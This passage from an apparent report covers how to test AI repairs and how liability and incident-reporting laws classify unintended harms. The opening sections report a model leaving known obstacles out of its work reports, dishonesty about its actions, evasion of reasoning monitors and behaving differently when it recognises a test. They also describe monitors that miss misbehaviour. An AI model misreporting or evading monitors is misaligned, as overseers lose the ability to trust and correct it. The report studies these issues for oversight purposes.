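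OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's own safety report, that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show how far OpenAI repaired the two faults in GPT-6.1. Leaving out obstacles looks related to GPT-6.1's dishonesty about its actions, but OpenAI would need to find out whether both have the same cause.

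### Checking the repair

The Department of Defense requires its programmes to check both that a safety measure is in place and that it works. The second check is needed because a rental company, for example, could confirm that every car had new anti-theft software and its cars could still get stuck on the ferry.

Testers should first reproduce the harm in the old version. If they cannot, a clean result from the new version is little evidence that the repair worked. A good test of sycophancy in GPT-4o would cover the version before the April update, the April version and the repaired one. If the April version did not score worst, the test would be suspect. If the version before it also scored badly, the rollback would have been only a partial repair.

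Testers also need enough trials to tell whether a repair worked. Suppose a harm occurs once in every 1,000 uses. Even if the repair did nothing, testers would have a 74% chance of seeing no harm in 300 uses. That chance would fall to 5% at about 3,000 uses. A week without harm can therefore be weak evidence that a repair worked, especially if few people used the product.

A repair can also make a harm harder to detect. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This result from a large test is encouraging, but the flags would also halve if both models misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases from the old model and only 40 from the new one. People can check for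 this by reading a random sample of unflagged tasks.

In the safety report that Mowshowitz discusses, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Developers should therefore compare test results with records of real work before concluding that a repair worked.

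Testing before release cannot cover later changes in users, settings or connected products. The Department of Defense requires its programmes to keep tracking hazards throughout a system's life, and an authorised person must accept the risk again if it turns out to be higher than expected. A company could do the same with a dated entry that names the person responsible for the next check.

### Signs of a wrong classification

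If a harm keeps returning in new forms, the team may have treated a faulty goal as a faulty build. One recurrence is weak evidence of this, because teams also make bad patches. Suppose the team starts with a 10% estimate that the goal is at fault, and that a patch fails 20% of the time if the build is at fault and always fails if the goal is at fault. After one failed patch, the estimate rises to about 36%. After a second, independent failure, it rises to about 74%. The team should then examine the goal, even if a third patch would be easy.

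If designers keep adding exceptions to a requirement for cases nobody had thought of, the requirement itself is usually bad. The rental company could add an exception for ferries, then others for tow trucks, trailers and trains that carry cars. Each would be reasonable, but together they suggest that movement with the engine off is a poor sign of theft. A few exceptions don't prove much, since some good rules need them.

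Teams can also make the opposite mistake and redesign a system that needs only a small correction. Suppose a clinic updates its appointment software and patients begin to receive one another's reminders because the update swapped two columns in a table. A programmer could fix this in an hour. Managers instead set up a six-month review of whether the clinic should send automatic reminders at all, and patients keep receiving the wrong messages in the meantime.

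If a harm starts right after one change, or appears in only one version or at one site, the team has good reason to try a small correction first. They should test it on a copy of the system, using the cases that went wrong. If the harm disappears in the copy and doesn't return once the correction is in use, the team has avoided a redesign. The clinic can correct its swapped columns now and still hold its review.

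People become attached to their first diagnosis, so it helps to write down in advance what would change it. The rental company's entry might read: "We are treating this as a missing exception for ferries. If the device disables another parked car within a year, or anyone asks for a third exception, we will replace the motion trigger." Someone outside the team that wrote the patch should check the entry after a year.

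## How liability and incident-reporting rules use the distinction

After repairing a product, its maker may still have to pay for harm the product has already caused, or report the problem to a regulator. Liability and reporting rules already classify unintended outcomes, in ways that partly match the error framing and the function framing. The category can change a company's obligations, so its staff may have a reason to prefer one description before they know which is true.

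### Manufacturing and design defects in US law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and the states differ. Many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary with no legal force of its own. Under the Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. Inadequate warnings are a separate kind of defect.

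| | Manufacturing defect | Design defect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of comparison | The maker's own design | A reasonable alternative design |
| What the claimant must prove | The product departed from its design when it left the seller, and the departure caused the harm | The risk was foreseeable, a practical alternative would have reduced it, and its absence made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm |
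| Does it help the maker to have been careful? | No | Indirectly, since a careful maker is more likely to have chosen a reasonable design |
| Products affected | Usually one unit or batch | Every unit |

A manufacturing defect closely fits the error framing. In a design defect claim, the claimant challenges the design itself and can win even if every unit was built as designed.

Unlike Baker's definition of malfunction, the law on design defects also addresses which conditions designers ought to plan for. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect people in collisions, because collisions are foreseeable even though they aren't a car's intended use. Courts across the country later accepted this, so a carmaker can't escape liability by planning for fewer conditions.

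California makes design-defect claims easier to prove than the Restatement does. A claimant there can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Software faults can be hard to classify as manufacturing or design defects. Floridi and colleagues' program that adds instead of multiplying resembles a manufacturing defect because it departs from its intended design, but it also resembles a design defect because every copy has the same fault. The classification matters because a claimant needs to propose an alternative design only for a design defect. US courts have also disagreed about whether software is a "product".

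These rules give companies conflicting reasons to choose a label. The maker of a physical product will usually prefer to blame one bad unit, because everyone who bought the product can use a finding against the design. A software company might avoid the word "bug" because it fears admitting a departure from its design. If it writes "working as designed" instead, it has good evidence against a manufacturing defect, but it has also told the claimant's lawyers that it chose the behaviour. UnitedHealth's statement that its model was designed to predict cost would have had both effects in a product liability case.

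### The safety that people are entitled to expect

*Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), the EU's Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), uses a single test for both kinds of defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts apply this test from the viewpoint of the public at large, and consider safety rather than fitness for use. A kettle that boils water well but gives people electric shocks is therefore defective, while a safe kettle that takes ten minutes to boil is not.

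The directive covers software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability does not depend on fault, so a claimant need not show that the developer was careless.

Several of the circumstances that courts must consider concern products that work as designed:

- **Foreseeable use.** This includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product safe in law by listing every possible side effect.
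- **Other products.** Courts consider the foreseeable effects of products that people will use with this one, so two sound devices that interact dangerously can lead to liability.
- **Learning after sale.** A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. An AI developer could not defend itself by showing that nobody had written the behaviour.

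A product's function matters only when its whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm. Courts then take into account any failure to prevent damage.

A better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective, though it could make the older one misfunction in Floridi and colleagues' sense. This rule gives manufacturers some protection when they release an improved version, but a claimant could still use the improvement as one piece of evidence.

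Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court will presume a defect if the harm came from an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. Claimants harmed by an obvious error therefore have an easier case than those harmed by a product that worked normally. A second presumption reduces this advantage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. They do not have to explain how an AI system works inside. Defendants can try to rebut either presumption.

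A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant, so a company that never looked for a discoverable defect cannot use this defence, and neither can one that found the defect and went ahead. Of the four classes described earlier, the defence covers only unforeseeable outcomes.

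The directive would be of little help to the patients whom the hospital risk score ranked too low. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data that people don't use for work. It does not cover discrimination alone, so a patient could not claim merely for being ranked unfairly. A patient whose untreated diabetes became an emergency might have a claim, but would have to answer the argument that the hospital's cut-off or the doctor's review was the real cause.

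### When the directive applies

The directive applies to products placed on the EU market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive that it replaces. Some sources give a different date because the original text covered products marketed "after 9 December". *Liability for defective products*, an online summary from the European Parliament, repeats that wording. A correction changed it to "after 8 December", according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith's survey of progress in the member states. Software sold before 9 December 2026 may come under the new rules later, because an update that substantially modifies a product counts as putting a new one on the market.

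All 27 member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December, but many were late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

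National laws will also differ on foreseeability. The directive lets states remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. Germany keeps the defence, except for genetically engineered products. A software company could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same undiscoverable fault. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the courts' treatment of ordinary software errors to become clear only with the first judgments.

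### The social media design trials of 2026

Two US juries considered harm from products that did what their designers wanted. In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley or KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) describes the claims and the result.

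Her lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll, which adds posts so that a feed never ends, and autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. They did this because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so a claim about harmful videos would probably have failed. During the five-week trial, the companies repeatedly objected to questions that they thought were about content.

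In March, the jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Instagram, and by Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed strict product liability claims in this group of cases but allowed negligence claims, which depend on whether a company took reasonable care. The jurors therefore did not decide whether Instagram had a design defect in the Restatement's sense, and nobody had to show that infinite scroll had malfunctioned. Negligence and design defect are similar in practice, because both require people to judge the design against something its makers could reasonably have done instead.

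Meta publicly argued that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This disputes the cause of the harm more than the quality of the design. The argument is serious because one person's history cannot show what would have happened without Instagram. But under California law a substantial factor need not be the only cause, so the jury could accept that the plaintiff's problems were complex and still find against Meta.

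Judge Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube planned to appeal too. The case could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. An appeals court might still decide that a claim about an endless feed is really a claim about the posts in it, which would make Section 230 relevant again.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety. In that case, brought by state prosecutors, the jury set a penalty of $375 million, more than sixty times the Los Angeles total. Meta said it would appeal. The sums are hard to compare because the Los Angeles jury awarded compensatory and punitive damages to one person, while the New Mexico jury penalised Meta for its conduct towards the public across the state.

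Both verdicts show that "working as designed" is a weak defence when the claimant objects to the design itself. They are not scientific evidence about how social media affects teenagers in general.

### What counts as an incident

Reporting rules determine which events a company must tell the authorities about, whether or not anyone sues. Whether an event qualifies often depends on whether the rule's definition of a reportable event requires a malfunction.

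Under US medical device rules, a malfunction is a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". Manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. They must also report when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, even if it did not malfunction. They therefore do not have to report a near miss if the device worked as designed.

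The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Because the definition lists "incident" separately from "malfunctioning", it presumably also covers harm from a system that works as designed. The main reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk classification.

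The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has the broadest definition of an AI incident: an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm, including violations of human rights. If harm is plausible but has not happened, the OECD calls the event a hazard. The definition creates no legal duty, but governments can use it when they write their own rules.

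California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only the most advanced AI models. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in specified ways.
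3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the second clearly includes a model that does what its user wants, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. The others involve a security breach or a model that departs from its developer's control.

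New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if it was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The test was therefore whether a user had requested the behavior. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's, but with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

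To compare the definitions, suppose the hospital risk score places a diabetic patient below the cut-off. The patient misses the extra care and later has a life-threatening emergency. The software predicted the patient's spending accurately. For the table, suppose also that the device rules and the AI Act cover the product. In reality they might not, since in 2016 Congress excluded much administrative health software from the definition of a device.

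| Rule | Must the company report the emergency? | Must it report the unequal ranking before anyone is hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| US device reporting | Yes, if the score may have contributed | Only if the ranking is a malfunction |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if a link to the score is reasonably likely | Yes, if the ranking breaches anti-discrimination law |
| OECD definition | It counts as an incident, but there is no duty to report | It counts as an incident if it violates rights, and otherwise probably as a hazard |
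| SB 53 | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No | No |

The entry for US device reporting in the last column depends on the product's intended performance, which the rules take from how the manufacturer labels and markets it. The unequal ranking was a malfunction if the manufacturer said the product would find patients who need care, but if it said only that the product would predict cost, it had nothing to report until a patient was seriously harmed. A manufacturer could therefore report less by describing its product more narrowly, and regulators would see fewer early warnings. Company filings to investors have a similar gap where harm to other people costs the company little.

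California and New York kept their definitions narrow partly because a small office that receives thousands of reports about ordinary errors may miss the one about a model evading its developer's controls. The laws were also written for catastrophes, and other rules cover discrimination in health care. But neither state will learn through these laws about a widely used model that moderately harms many people while working as its developer intended.

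### Whether the law should consider intention

The strongest reason to ignore a manufacturer's intention when compensating people is that the injured person has no good way to prove it. The manufacturer has the design documents and test results, and its staff know what they discussed. Requiring proof of intention would also give companies a reason to write less down. The European Parliament and Council add that liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. "Only" seems too strong, since New Zealand has compensated most accidental injuries from a public scheme since 1974, regardless of fault. But where people have to claim from the manufacturer, their medical bills are the same whether it intended the injury, accepted the risk or never considered it.

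One objection to strict liability is that a company may have to pay for harm it took every reasonable step to avoid, and may therefore decide not to sell a useful product. The defence for undiscoverable defects partly answers this objection by leaving the cost with the injured person, which is why some countries reject it.

The law on punitive damages reflects the view that knowingly accepting a danger to others is usually worse than failing to notice it. In California, a claimant must show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the best-known case about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld the lower sum in 1981 because there was evidence that Ford's managers had known of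 the danger and decided against inexpensive repairs. A rule that punished only intended harm would not have applied, because the managers had not wanted anyone to be hurt.

Deterrence gives courts a reason to consider intention mainly because people who know they are doing harm are more likely to hide it and so escape liability. Suppose a product does $3 million of harm to each of ten people, but only one of them sues and wins. The company pays $3 million for $30 million of harm, so it has too little reason to change the product. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that courts should correct for this by multiplying damages according to the chance of escaping liability, which here means by ten. The same calculation applies to harm that nobody foresaw.

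Punishing people for what they knew can also discourage them from finding out. Courts can limit this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they cannot easily tell when someone has skipped a test. It helps to keep the duty to report separate from the decision to punish, as US aviation has done since the 1970s. Pilots report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for a violation if it was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

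A similar rule could require AI developers to report any serious harm without first deciding whether the system had malfunctioned. Investigators would later consider what the developer had known. Developers would still worry that claimants could use the reports against them, and in Europe the new directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. Lawmakers could encourage honest reporting by keeping the reports out of court, but injured people would then lose some of the best evidence of what went wrong.
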